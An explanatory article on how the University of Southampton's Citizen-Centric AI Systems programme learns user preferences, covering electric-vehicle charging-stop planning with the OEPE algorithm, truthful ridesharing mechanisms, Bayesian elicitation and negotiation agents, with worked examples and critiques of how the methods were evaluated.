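# How the Citizen-Centric AI Systems programme learns what people want

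## The programme and the problem of learning preferences

Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) is a research programme at the University of Southampton in England on software that makes everyday decisions for people, such as where an electric car should stop to charge, when to heat a house and who should share a taxi. Sebastian Stein, a professor in the university's School of Electronics and Computer Science, leads it. The software it studies needs information about what its users want. The group surveyed 1,200 drivers of electric cars about how they choose charging stations on long journeys and found that their preferences varied widely, as Stein (2022) reported in the talk *Citizen-Centric AI Systems*. A single setting for everyone would suit some of those drivers badly, but few people would complete a long questionnaire to get a personal one.

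### Funding and present status

The programme grew out of a Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The University of Southampton announced the fellowship on 27 November 2020 in *Artificial intelligence re-imagined to tackle society's challenges with people at its heart*. The fellowship was worth £1.4 million over five years, for work on home energy, on-demand transport and disaster response. Stein was one of 15 researchers funded under the scheme, which had £20 million of government money, according to the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI*. The partners included Siemens Mobility, Thales and IBM Research.

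According to Stein's 2022 slides, the fellowship runs from 2021 to 2025, so on the original timetable it is over, but the group is still active. CCAIS lists six postdoctoral researchers and seven PhD students, and its website still describes the fellowship in the present tense. In June 2026, three members took four pieces of work to BuildSys, a conference on energy-efficient buildings (CCAIS, 2026). The work covered home batteries, simulated building occupants and indoor temperature, topics not closely related to preference learning. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) credits the fellowship and two other grants for support. However, that work began in 2024, so the credit does not show whether the fellowship is still providing funding.

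Stein and Elnaz Shafipour, a former member of the group, turned one line of research into a company, EVtonomy, whose app suggests charging stops. According to CCAIS's *EVtonomy* (2023), the app learns how a driver weighs charging time against cost and which facilities the driver cares about. OEPE, the programme's algorithm for learning from route choices, addresses the same problem.

### Four requirements and a personal agent

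*Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* (Stein and Yazdanpanah, 2023) sets out what the programme is trying to build. In a multiagent system, many programs, companies and people with partly conflicting interests have to reach decisions together, as in a power grid or a city's transport. The paper uses "citizen" to mean anyone who uses such a system or is directly affected by it.

The team sets four requirements for a citizen-centric AI system. A citizen-aware system has information about individuals' preferences, needs and constraints, and respects their privacy. A citizen-beneficial system acts to maximise people's utility and may offer incentives for behaviour that helps society. A citizen-sensitive system makes fair and inclusive decisions, and a citizen-auditable system explains its decisions so that people can respond and get the system changed. In 2024 the team proposed the same four principles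 to the UK Parliament for the government's own use of AI, in evidence that appears in CCAIS's *Outputs*.

Preference learning belongs under citizen-awareness, but the other requirements also depend on it. Software cannot maximise a person's utility without estimating it, and dividing scarce chargers fairly requires some idea of how much each driver needs one.

A personal agent, software that acts for one citizen, learns that citizen's preferences and deals with outside companies on their behalf. In Stein and Yazdanpanah's design, the agent learns from private data, such as travel or health records, that stay on the citizen's own device or with a trusted third party. It might book an autonomous taxi for the morning commute, or run the heating when renewable power is cheap. The taxi firm runs its own algorithms and receives at most the data relevant to the booking, within limits the citizen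 sets.

This arrangement makes learning harder. A company with the records of millions of customers can guess a newcomer's tastes from people who resemble them. A personal agent has one person's records, and at first hardly any of those. In the 2022 talk Stein put three questions about preference learning:

- How can an agent cope with sparse data?
- How can it elicit information from citizens while keeping their mental effort to a minimum?
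- How can it transfer what it has learned from one citizen to another?

The solutions affect one another. More questions would solve the shortage of data, but they would add to the questioning burden, the time and mental effort the user spends answering. Transfer between people would spare the user some questions, but only if other people shared some of their data.

Stein and Yazdanpanah call fast learning from sparse data an open challenge and name some techniques that might help. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Discrete choice models infer what matters to people from their choices among a few described options. Targeted preference elicitation focuses on the questions most worth asking. To transfer knowledge between agents, they propose "preference aggregators", third parties that would anonymise data from many agents and pass on general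 patterns, so that a new agent could start from a reasonable guess. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and does not test any of these proposals.

Researchers elsewhere have arrived at similar designs. Wang, Tripathi and Sensoy, of Amazon, proposed in 2026 that personal agents should keep an ordinary-language profile of a user's tastes, which the user can read and edit. Each item has a number for its importance, which the agent learns locally.

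Schneiders and colleagues used workshops to explore what a personal agent should be for, which none of these techniques determines. Members of the public, eight in one workshop and six in another, completed stories about an AI agent and built models of agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. They produced 14 artefacts, and 43 people from government, industry and other organisations then judged which of them might work. The researchers report that turning these ideas into buildable software was itself a challenge, and they concede that their own introduction to AI may have influenced the participants. Workshops like these can shape an agent's purpose, but they don't reveal specific preferences, such as whether its owner would wait twenty minutes longer at a charger to save £8.

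### Preferences, choices and weights

Whether to wait the twenty minutes is a matter of preference. A preference is a person's ranking of the options, or the trade-offs between features that produce that ranking. A choice is picking one of the available options. An observer can see a choice but has to infer the preference behind it.

The usual link between them is a utility function, a formula that scores each option so that preferred options score higher. In its simplest form it is linear:

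u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the option, such as its price. Each w is a weight that measures how much that feature matters to this person. Suppose a driver can stop at a fast, expensive charger or a slow, cheap one. Here x₁ is the charging time in minutes and x₂ is the cost in pounds. Drivers want less of both, so the weights are negative. A driver in a hurry might have weights of −0.5 for time and −1 for cost, and a thrifty driver −0.2 and −1.

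| Charger | Time | Cost | Utility, hurried driver | Utility, thrifty driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 min | £20 | −35 | −26 |
| Slow | 50 min | £12 | −37 | −22 |

The hurried driver prefers the fast charger, and the thrifty driver prefers the slow one. Only the ratio between a driver's two weights matters here, because doubling both would double every score without changing the ranking. A minute is worth 50p to the hurried driver and 20p to the thrifty driver.

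An agent has to estimate these numbers from a driver's choices. The slow charger saves £8 for 20 extra minutes, or 40p a minute. If a driver picks it, the agent can conclude that a minute is worth less than 40p to that driver, though not how much less. Suppose the agent then offers another pair, in which ten extra minutes save £3, and the driver pays to avoid the wait. A minute must then be worth more than 30p, so two answers have narrowed the weight to between 30p and 40p a minute. If the second pair had instead offered a saving of 80p a minute, the agent would have learned nothing, because it could have predicted the answer from the first choice.

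All of this holds only if the formula includes everything that influenced the driver's choice. A thrifty driver might pick the fast charger because it has a toilet and the slow one doesn't. An agent that considers only time and cost will conclude that a minute is worth more than 40p to this driver, and will keep recommending expensive chargers, even ones without toilets. A driver may also tap the wrong option or be in an unusual hurry that day. The linear form also assumes that the fiftieth minute of waiting bothers the driver as much as the fifth. An agent that treats one choice as proof of a preference, rather than as evidence, can permanently rule out the right weights.

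### When the answer affects other people

So far the driver has been choosing only for themselves. Preference elicitation means finding out one person's preferences at a time, by asking questions or offering choices. Aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision. (The "preference aggregators" in the 2023 paper instead pool data to help agents learn.) Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that looks for rules under which people with their own interests do well by behaving as the designer hopes, especially by reporting their preferences honestly.

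The distinction matters when, for example, three colleagues share an office thermostat. Two of them want 18 degrees and the third wants 22. If the system sets the temperature to the average of their reports, honest answers give 19.3 degrees, but the third colleague can raise it to 22 by reporting 30. The system then records a false preference, however good its elicitation software, because averaging rewards exaggeration. If the system takes the middle report instead, the office stays at 18 degrees however high the third colleague goes, and nobody gains by lying.

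Choosing the middle report discourages the lying that the average invites, but it does not accommodate the third colleague, whose preference the average does take into account. This is a drawback because Stein and Yazdanpanah want aggregation to take account of every citizen's preferences, not simply adopt what the majority likes.

In the 2020 announcement, Stein warned that systems that need people's information may "encourage people to misrepresent their requirements for personal benefit". Chargers, taxis and cheap electricity are all limited, so people who overstate their needs may get more, leaving less for others.

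The programme's worked example is ridesharing. Iwase, Stein and Gerding (2021), in *A Polynomial-time, Truthful, Individually Rational and Budget Balanced Ridesharing Mechanism*, start from the fact that shared vehicles make detours. A rider who dislikes detours has a reason to exaggerate. In their model a rider who shares has the utility

u = −γT − x

where T is the travel time including any waiting, x is the payment, and γ is what the rider would pay to avoid one unit of travel time. This is the linear form again, with weights of −γ on time and −1 on money. The system can track where people start and finish by GPS, but only the rider knows γ, and reports it with a slider in a phone app. Iwase and colleagues call a mechanism truthful if no rider can ever do better by reporting a false γ, whatever the other riders report.

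Their mechanism plans journeys one rider at a time, starting with whoever reports the highest value of time. Each rider pays a base fee that does not depend on their own report, plus a charge for the time they save by being higher in the order. The mechanism prices that time using the reports of the riders ranked below them.

A made-up example shows why riders don't gain by lying about what their time is worth. Suppose a rider who values a minute at 20p reports 60p, overtakes someone who reported 50p, and arrives ten minutes sooner. The rider pays an extra £5 for time worth only £2 to them. Understating fails too, because if a rider who values a minute at 60p reports less than 50p and falls behind the 50p rider, they save £5 but lose ten minutes worth £6 to them.

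Besides honest reporting, Iwase and colleagues required that the payments cover the fuel, that no rider end up worse off than in an ordinary taxi, and that a computer can find the answer in reasonable time. The best-known truthful method, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, recovered only 52% of the fuel costs in their small simulations, which had three riders and two vehicles. Their own mechanism met all four conditions in those simulations, at a total cost to riders and system 8.6% above the best possible. Some loss is unavoidable, since an older theorem rules out any mechanism that is optimal as well as truthful, self-financing and acceptable to every rider. They then ran larger tests with trip patterns from New York taxi data. These tests involved no people using a slider, only simulated riders who had evenly spaced values of time and reported them correctly.

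The result matters especially for personal agents. An owner has little reason to deceive an agent that works only for them. But the agent is supposed to act for its owner when it deals with a taxi firm, and Stein and Yazdanpanah would let it reveal information selectively when that benefits the owner. Even an agent that knows its owner's preferences perfectly might therefore distort what it reports to the firm, unless the firm's rules make that pointless.

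A truthful mechanism also assumes that riders know their own γ. It gives them a reason to set the slider honestly, but that doesn't help someone who has never considered what a minute is worth. Drivers planning their own charging stops have the same difficulty, although they have no reason to lie. Few of them could state their weights, so the software has to infer them from the routes they choose.

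## Learning a driver's preferences from route choices

The programme's work on charging began with a survey of drivers. Between 19 April and 5 May 2022, the researchers questioned 1,278 people who had charged an electric car on a long journey, according to the University of Southampton's *New app to assist drivers of electric vehicles*. Some respondents answered online, and others gave interviews at rapid-charging stations in Cobham, Fleet and Winchester or at Fully Charged LIVE, an electric-vehicle event in Farnborough. All four places are in southern England, and people at the event were probably keener on electric cars than most owners, so the sample may not represent British drivers.

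*Personalised electric vehicle charging stop planning through online estimators* (Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu, 2024) reports that over a third of respondents were not satisfied with charging on long journeys. It cites a 2022 government survey that found a similar level of dissatisfaction with public charging. GreenFleet's *EV drivers' confidence in long-distance journeys falls* reports that 58% of battery-electric drivers felt confident about long journeys in the second year of a Department for Transport tracker survey, down from 64% in the previous round.

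In the part of the 2022 survey most useful for preference learning, respondents ranked up to ten of 17 possible reasons for choosing a charging station on a long journey. Nine reasons concern charging and how easy it is to get: speed, overall cost, clear prices, easy payment, membership of the charging network, a small detour, good reviews, a station that isn't usually busy, and live information on availability. The other eight concern the site: a safe location, shelter, provision for accessibility needs, restrooms, food, shops, baby-changing facilities and a nearby playground.

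Some drivers cared most about time, others about total cost or a particular facility. But a ranking doesn't show how much extra time or money a driver would spend to get what they ranked first, and a route planner needs that information.

### How OEPE works

Shafipour and colleagues designed Online Estimators for Preference Elicitation (OEPE) to learn these trade-offs from the routes a driver picks. It starts with no information about the driver and uses no data from other people, so it suits a personal agent that has only its owner's records.

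OEPE keeps many guesses about the driver at once. Each guess is an estimator, a candidate set of weights with a count of its successes and a count of its failures. At the start the software draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and sets all the counts to zero. A round then goes like this:

1. The driver enters a start and a destination, and the software generates some possible routes. For each one it finds the shortest path, picks a random station near that path which the car can reach on its present charge, and repeats the process from there until the car can reach the destination.
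2. The software scores the routes with its current estimate of the driver's weights. It shows the driver the route with the highest score and a few others that it picks at random.
3. The driver chooses one.
4. The software checks every estimator against all the choices the driver has made so far. The success count is the number of those choices that the estimator's weights predict correctly. An estimator that predicts none of them gets a failure, and after too many failures the software removes it.
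5. New estimators fill the gaps. Most of them combine weights from successful estimators, and the rest are random. The software discards any newcomer that predicts none of the driver's past choices.
6. The software averages the estimators' weights to get its new estimate of the driver.

The average in the last step counts successful estimators more heavily:

W = (s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

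Each w is one estimator's whole set of weights, and each s is that estimator's success count. An estimator with six successes has three times the influence of one with two.

The third step is a small discrete choice experiment. Shafipour and colleagues show drivers more than two options at a time, whereas much earlier work asked people to compare only two, because each choice then provides more information. A driver who picks one route out of three has preferred it to both of the others.

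For the fifth step, the software keeps a separate pool of successful weights for each feature. A weight enters its pool again every time its estimator succeeds, so weights with a good record are more likely to appear in new estimators. The idea comes from genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by recombining parts of earlier ones.

### A worked round

Suppose only two features matter, speed and cheapness, and each route has a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, where higher is better. The software has three estimators and shows the driver three routes. The table gives each estimator's utility for each route.

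| Estimator's weights (speed, cheapness) | Route A (0.9, 0.2) | Route B (0.5, 0.6) | Route C (0.1, 0.9) | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.35 | A |
| (0.2, 0.7) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.65 | C |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.51 | A |

The driver picks route A, the fast and expensive one. This counts as a success for the first and third estimators and a failure for the second. The new estimate is the average of the two successful ones, (0.7, 0.4).

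This estimate is less precise than it looks. If both weights are positive, preferring A to the other two routes shows only that speed matters more to the driver than low cost. Estimators of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.51, 0.50) would have been just as successful. The values 0.7 and 0.4 depend on which estimators happened to be in the set.

Another round helps to distinguish between the estimators. Suppose the next journey offers two routes, with scores of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.7). The first estimator predicts the faster route and the third predicts the cheaper one. If the driver picks the faster route again, the first estimator has two successes and the third still has one, so the average moves to about (0.73, 0.37), ignoring any new estimators.

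If the driver taps the cheaper route by mistake, the average moves the other way, to (0.55, 0.5). OEPE doesn't rule out weights because of one mistake, so the first estimator stays in the set and can recover in later rounds.

One weakness of the design is that it starts without any assumptions about drivers. Half of the random starting weights are negative, which with scores like these would mean that the driver wants a slower or more expensive route. With four features, only about one random estimator in 16 has four positive weights. The method therefore uses early rounds to learn that people dislike paying more.

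Recombining weights can also reverse a preference. Estimators with weights (0.8, 0.3) and (0.08, 0.03) rank all routes identically, because one pair is ten times the other. If the software takes 0.08 from one pool and 0.3 from the other, the new estimator gives more weight to cheapness, while both original estimators give it less. The check on past choices removes some of these mixtures, but a new estimator needs only one correct prediction to pass.

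### Testing it on simulated drivers

Shafipour and colleagues tested OEPE on a grid of 10 × 10 cells with 20 charging stations and one of 20 × 20 cells with 80. Each station had a charging speed between 10 and 300 kW and a price between 1p and 100p per kilowatt-hour, and might have a restaurant, a restroom or both. Cars set off with the battery 50% to 90% full and had a maximum range of 30 to 300 miles. OEPE kept 100 estimators, generated ten routes for each journey, showed the driver three of them and had 20 rounds to learn. The paper mentions ten scenarios per grid in one place and 200 scenarios in another, so the total number of runs is unclear.

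The simulated drivers had preferences based on 1,000 of the survey's respondents. The researchers used four of the 17 reasons (speed, cost, food and restrooms) and converted each respondent's ranking into weights with the formula

weight = 1 / rank

In the paper's example, a respondent ranked cost second, speed third, food fifth and restrooms seventh, so the formula gives them weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. (The paper prints 1/5 for cost, which appears to be a misprint.) The respondent's top priority was a station that isn't usually busy, a feature the simulation leaves out.

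The evaluation compared OEPE with three other methods. A decision tree classifies cases through a series of tests on their features. A discrete choice model estimates the weights that make a person's actual choices most probable. A deep Q-network is a reinforcement learning method that learns from rewards (in this case, the driver's utility) how much each action is worth.

The researchers measured how far each method's weights were from the driver's true weights, averaged over the four features. From the second round onwards, OEPE had the smallest error, which fell almost continuously. It needed significantly fewer rounds than the others to bring the error down to 0.01. The other three methods did not appear to converge, so the number of rounds they needed is hard to interpret. The researchers also measured the gap between the route the driver chose and the best one available. On this measure,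 OEPE overtook the others within a few rounds.

These results, which the abstract describes as based on real preference data, combine real drivers' rankings with choices made by a program. No driver used OEPE in the test. The simulated drivers always picked the route with the highest utility, calculated with the same linear formula that OEPE assumes. OEPE tolerates occasional mistakes, which should help with real drivers, but the test does not show how many it can tolerate.

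The conversion from ranks to weights is also an assumption. It makes a driver's first priority twice as important as the second and the ninth almost equal to the tenth, but nothing in the survey supports those proportions. A driver who ranked cost just above speed might consider them nearly equal, or might care about cost ten times as much. The formula also gives no weight for a feature that a respondent left out of their ten, and the paper does not explain how the researchers handled this.

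Some of the good results on route quality come from the driver's own choosing. The "best" route in the test is the best of ten random ones, and a driver who chooses the best of three drawn at random from those ten will on average get a route ranked between second and third. All four methods had this advantage, so it doesn't explain why OEPE beat the others, but it means that good routes alone don't show successful learning.

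Twenty rounds would also take a long time in practice, because each round in the model is a new journey. A driver who makes one long trip a month would need 20 months to complete them. The claim that OEPE learns within a few rounds therefore matters for whether anyone could use it.

### The size of the weights

A more basic problem is that the error in the test depends on both the size of a driver's weights and the ratios between them, but choices reveal only the ratios, as with the fast and slow chargers earlier.

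One respondent might rank speed, cost, food and restrooms first, second, third and fourth, which gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Another might rank them second, fourth, sixth and eighth, with other reasons in between, which gives weights exactly half as large (1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8). Both would pick the same route every time, so OEPE would have the same evidence about each of them. Yet their weights differ by 0.26 on average, so any single estimate would be off by an average of at least 0.13 for one of them.

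If OEPE achieved an error of 0.01, its weights would usually rank routes correctly. But a method that learns only from choices can't achieve that error for both of these drivers. Something else would have to fix the size of the weights, and the paper describes no step that rescales them before the comparison. The random start influences their size because all the weights begin between −1 and 1, but the researchers chose that range, and it contains no information about any particular driver.

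The same measure could make a good method look bad. A standard discrete choice model gives each route i the probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where u is the route's utility and the sum covers all the routes on offer. With the weights from the worked round, (0.7, 0.4), the model gives route A a probability of 38%. If the weights are ten times as large, the probability is 73%, and if they are a hundred times as large, it is over 99.9%. Simulated drivers never make mistakes, so once the model has weights that predict all their choices, making those weights larger always improves the fit. Unless the researchers penalise large weights, the model's estimates will grow without limit. It could then predict every choice correctly and still have an enormous error, which may be why the discrete choice model did so badly. A decision tree has no weights of this kind in the first place, and the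 paper doesn't explain how the researchers obtained them from one.

The second measure has a similar flaw, because it scores the best route with the driver's true weights but the chosen route with the estimated ones. Suppose the true weights are (0.7, 0.4), the estimate is (0.35, 0.2), and the driver takes route A, the best available. Route A's utility is 0.71 with the true weights and 0.355 with the estimated ones, so the measure shows a large gap even though the driver has lost nothing.

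The researchers could easily calculate better measures from the same simulations. They could score both routes with the true weights, or count how often OEPE's top-ranked route was the driver's actual favourite. To assess the weights themselves, they could compare ratios, such as how many pence a minute is worth. Shafipour and colleagues said they would release their code and data on publication, which would let others calculate these measures too.

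The researchers note that their survey may have missed unusual preferences and that the test used a limited number of participants and routes. They also note that the grids had no traffic, roadworks or unavailable chargers, and that real drivers may be distracted or stressed when choosing. Preferences may also depend on who is in the car and whether the driver is in a hurry, and the researchers hope to include these factors in future work. They call for large trials on real roads.

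### The EVtonomy app

The survey also led to the EVtonomy app. *Electric Vehicle Charging on Long Journeys* (Shafipour Yourdshahi and Stein, 2022) presented the findings as a policy brief. According to *Sebastian Stein's New Things Fund Blog* (Stein, 2023), they discussed the brief at the Royal Society with industry leaders and officials from the Office for Zero Emission Vehicles, and some attendees became mentors to the project. In September 2023, UKTN's *Evtonomy founder* reported that the app had not yet launched. In October, Stein described it as a prototype and said the team had won further research-council funding to develop it.

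The version that the team demonstrated at a conference in 2024 used a settings page instead of learning from route choices. Augustin, Shafipour and Stein explain in the CCAIS demonstration paper that new users enter their preferences for cost and driving time on this page, which gives the software two weights between 0 and 1. The software then searches for the route with the lowest weighted total of time and cost, using a public register of 25,801 charging stations. The team still planned to add a way to find restaurants and restrooms. The settings page makes the app useful from the first journey, whereas OEPE needs several. But drivers have to state the trade-off that OEPE was supposed to work out for them.

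Neither the demonstration paper nor CCAIS's project page for the app reports a trial with users, and CCAIS's list of the group's publications since 2024 includes no field trial of OEPE or EVtonomy. The list does include EVMapSim, a 2026 simulator that models more than 10,000 electric cars driving across the UK road network while chargers fail and queues form. Its purpose is to study how reliable the charging network is, but it could supply some of the realism that the grids lacked.

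A working app would also need live data on chargers. Arcanjo, Buermann and colleagues told the government in *Data for AI in the energy system* that this data is hard to get. Regulations require charging companies to publish it, but each company covers only its own network, often unreliably and in its own format. Commercial services combine the data but charge for access. The researchers want a single free source for all of the UK's roughly 119,000 public charge points. Missing data would make the routes worse, and it could also mislead an algorithm like OEPE. If a driver avoids a station because its charger is broken, and the software has no record of the fault, it will treat the detour as evidence of the driver's preferences.

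## Bayesian beliefs and the cost of asking questions

After each journey, OEPE produces a single set of weights for the driver, with no measure of how reliable they are. The software therefore has no basis for deciding whether another question would be worth the driver's time. Bayesian elicitation provides that basis by keeping a probability for each possible set of preferences and updating those probabilities after every answer.

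OEPE stores counts of correct predictions, which behave differently from probabilities. This matters because Shafipour and colleagues write that their agent refines its "belief" about the driver, a word that suggests a Bayesian method.

### Probabilities and success counts

Suppose a driver is equally likely to be one of two types. Type T cares mostly about time and type C mostly about cost. The software asks which of two routes the driver prefers.

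| Type | Value of route A | Value of route B | Chance of answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0.3 |

The chances allow for mistaken choices. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would give the answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the driver says A, the probability of type T becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

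If the driver says B, it falls to 0.10 / 0.45, or about 0.22.

If OEPE had just two fixed estimators, one for each type, then after one choice of A the type T estimator would have one success and the other none. Type T would get all the influence on the average, compared with 73% under Bayes' rule. After ten choices, eight of them A, the type T estimator would have eight successes and the other two, giving type T 80% of the influence, compared with 99.5% under Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule gives such a high figure because eight choices of A in ten is typical of a type T driver and very rare for a type C driver. Counting successes therefore gives type T too much influence at first and too little later. The real OEPE has 100 estimators and keeps replacing them, so the figures would differ, but it also adds up successes, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities.

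OEPE also treats all failed predictions alike. A Bayesian method can treat choosing a slightly worse route as a likely slip and choosing a much worse one as strong evidence against the weights.

This requires someone to specify how often people make mistakes. The 73% is calibrated only if the starting probabilities and the error rates are right. Calibrated means that about 73% of the drivers who get that figure really are type T. OEPE doesn't need error rates and is simpler to run. It also needs no data from other people, and neither does a Bayesian method that starts by treating all weights as equally likely. OEPE's random start makes much the same assumption.

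A programmer could combine the two by multiplying each estimator's influence by the probability that its weights give to the driver's choice. In the three-route example from the previous section, the standard discrete choice formula would leave the estimator that wrongly predicted route C with 27% of the influence, whereas OEPE leaves it with none.

### What an answer is worth

Without asking anything, the software should recommend route A, which has an expected utility of 6.5 against 6 for route B. If it asks, there is a 55% chance that the driver says A. Route A is then worth 8.09 on average. There is a 45% chance that the driver says B, in which case the software switches to route B, worth 7.11. The expected utility with the question is

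0.55 × 8.09 + 0.45 × 7.11 = 7.65

The value of information is the difference, 1.15. The software should ask only if the burden on the driver, measured on the same scale as the routes, is less than that. If drivers never made mistakes, the expected utility would be 9 and the question would be worth 2.5, so the risk of a wrong answer removes more than half of the question's value.

Planning to ask a second time is worth far less, adding only 0.045 even if the driver's errors on the two occasions are independent. If the first answer was B, the second question has no value for the decision, because the software will recommend route B whatever the driver answers. If the first answer was A, a second answer of B makes route B the better recommendation, but only narrowly.

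Choosing questions for their value of information is therefore different from choosing them to reduce uncertainty. *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation* (2024) gives an agent a prior belief about the numbers in its user's utility function and looks for the queries that most reduce its uncertainty. By that standard, repeating the question after an answer of B is useful, because on average it makes the driver's type clearer. It doesn't improve today's journey, but it might help with later ones.

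### Pricing questions in a negotiation

The calculation needs a measure of how much trouble each question causes the user. Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, built such a measure into an agent that negotiates for its user. Both worked at Southampton, and Gerding now collaborates with CCAIS, but the paper predates the programme by about six years.

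For each possible deal, the agent has a probability distribution over what the deal is worth to the user and an estimate of the chance that the other side will accept it. It can ask the user for the exact value of a deal, but the cost of asking is subtracted from the final utility.

Baarslag and Gerding showed that this is a version of Pandora's problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. Someone faces a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it, and may stop at any time and keep the best prize found. Weitzman's rule gives each box an index z, which satisfies

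E[max(x − z, 0)] = c

where x is the unknown prize, c is the fee and E means the expected value. If the searcher already held a prize worth z, opening the box would exactly break even. The rule is to open the box with the highest index first, and to stop once the best prize so far is worth more than every remaining index. A computer only has to sort the indexes once, so the method stays fast with many possible deals.

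In the paper's example, an agent is buying software for a user called Alice, and the negotiation is nearly over. Having no deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question costs 0.2.

| Deal | Value to Alice | Chance the seller accepts | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The agent asks about deal 1 first. Deals 1 and 2 have the same expected value, but a question about deal 1 might reveal a value close to 1. If the answer is above 0.325, the agent accepts the deal. Otherwise it asks about deal 3 and proposes it whatever Alice says.

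This plan gives Alice about 0.35 on average, after subtracting the cost of the questions. The agent could instead propose deal 3 without asking her anything, which would give her 0.525 on average and could not leave her worse off than having no deal. Baarslag and Gerding rule this out because their agent may propose or accept only deals whose value it knows for certain. This restriction protects users from deals that are worse than no deal, but deal 3 carries no such risk, so Alice is asked questions she didn't need to answer. The strategy is optimal only among strategies that follow this restriction.

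The researchers tested the method in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each, running each scenario ten times and varying the cost of a question from 0 to 1. Between 0.1 and 0.7, the method earned significantly more than the alternatives, which included asking about everything, asking at random and asking about the deal with the highest expected value after costs. When questions were free, it did exactly as well as asking about everything. Above a cost of about 0.65, the best policy was to ask nothing and leave without a deal.

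The simulated users always gave exact values, and the agent's distributions were accurate by design because the researchers drew the true values from them. A real agent would have neither advantage. The researchers also chose the cost of a question themselves, although they suggest that research on human-computer interaction could supply a realistic figure and distinguish patient users from impatient ones. Other researchers have used similar costs. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* describes a 2020 competition in which agents began with a partial ranking of the outcomes and incurred a cost for each further query to the user.

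### Negotiating with real users

In *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (2022), Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues tested a related design on 132 Southampton students, who used their own phones to trade access to their contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and list of apps for points worth money. To make the choices matter, the researchers told the students that shared data would appear on a public website, and later revealed that this was untrue.

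The students formed four groups of 33, and each student went through eight rounds. The first group could only accept or decline a fixed offer. The second started from random permission settings and could change them. The third and fourth started from an offer that a software agent had negotiated and could also change it. Students lost 10 points each time they requested a new quote for changed settings.

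The agents used Weitzman's rule to decide which combinations of permissions to get quotes for. They learned about the students from the offers the students accepted or changed, without questioning them directly. The charge therefore covered quotes, not questions about preferences, and the researchers set it. Students who finished with fewer than 500 points received £5 regardless, so the charge did not affect their final payment.

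Agent 1 estimated weights for each student. It began with weights learned from students in the groups without an agent, but gave priority to the student's own choices when the two conflicted. Agent 2 sorted students into three privacy types, at first with a three-question survey and later by how many permissions they granted. It then used weights learned from earlier students of the same type.

Filipczuk and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of the five permission settings that a student left unchanged. Over the eight rounds, Agent 2 scored 65.2%, the random settings 60.8% and Agent 1, which learned about individuals, 58.9%. Agent 1 improved, however, and was ahead of both by the seventh round. The researchers suggest starting with types and moving to individual weights as data accumulates. The measure also overstates how well every method matched students' wishes. Random settings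 should match them about half the time, so a score of 60.8% suggests that students left some settings alone just because they were already there.

Students who could negotiate granted access over 2.5 times as often as those with fixed offers. Both groups regretted about 16% of the permissions they granted, with no significant difference between them. At that rate, the students who negotiated regretted far more disclosures because they shared far more, although the researchers present the result as a good one.

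The study also measured effort, which simulations cannot do. At the end, students used a 20-point scale from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, to rate how hard they had worked.

| Group | Mean effort |
|---|---|
| Fixed offers | 4.19 |
| Manual negotiation | 5.33 |
| Agent 1 | 5.88 |
| Agent 2 | 3.55 |

Filipczuk and colleagues report no significance test for these figures. From the standard deviations they give, the gap between the two agents is about 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, so the evidence that Agent 2 was less work than Agent 1 is fairly good. There is little evidence that Agent 2 was less work than simply accepting or declining fixed offers, because that gap is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

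All the students went through eight rounds, but those with Agent 1 reported 66% more effort than those with Agent 2, a difference that counting rounds would have missed. Shafipour and colleagues write that their choice experiment "effectively minimised cognitive load", but they counted rounds with simulated drivers, which make no mental effort.

### Choosing which options to show

A system can ask fewer questions by learning more from each one. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two routes gives at most 1 bit, and a choice among three gives at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Picking out one of 100 equally likely sets of weights would therefore take at least seven choices between two routes, or five among three. Because drivers make mistakes, the question about routes A and B above gives only 0.19 bits.

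Three routes also take longer to read than two. If each has four features, the driver compares twelve facts instead of eight, and the maximum information per fact is nearly the same. Showing three routes mainly reduces interruptions, so it helps most when being interrupted is more annoying than reading.

Which routes appear also matters, and OEPE picks all but its top-scoring one at random. Suppose there is also a route D, which both types of driver value at 7. It has the highest expected utility of any single route, so OEPE would always show it. But if there is room for only two routes and drivers choose without error, the best pair is A and B:

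| Routes shown | Type T picks | Type C picks | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | A (10) | D (7) | 8.5 |
| D and B | D (7) | B (8) | 7.5 |
| A and B | A (10) | B (8) | 9 |

A safe compromise is the best single recommendation, but it wastes a place on a list that could have something excellent for each type.

In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that when people choose without error, the best list to offer is also the best question of that size to ask. Any question with two possible answers leads to at most two different recommendations. A user shown both recommendations directly would do at least as well by picking the better one, so no such question can beat the best list of two. The same argument works for longer lists. With some kinds of error, the result holds only approximately.

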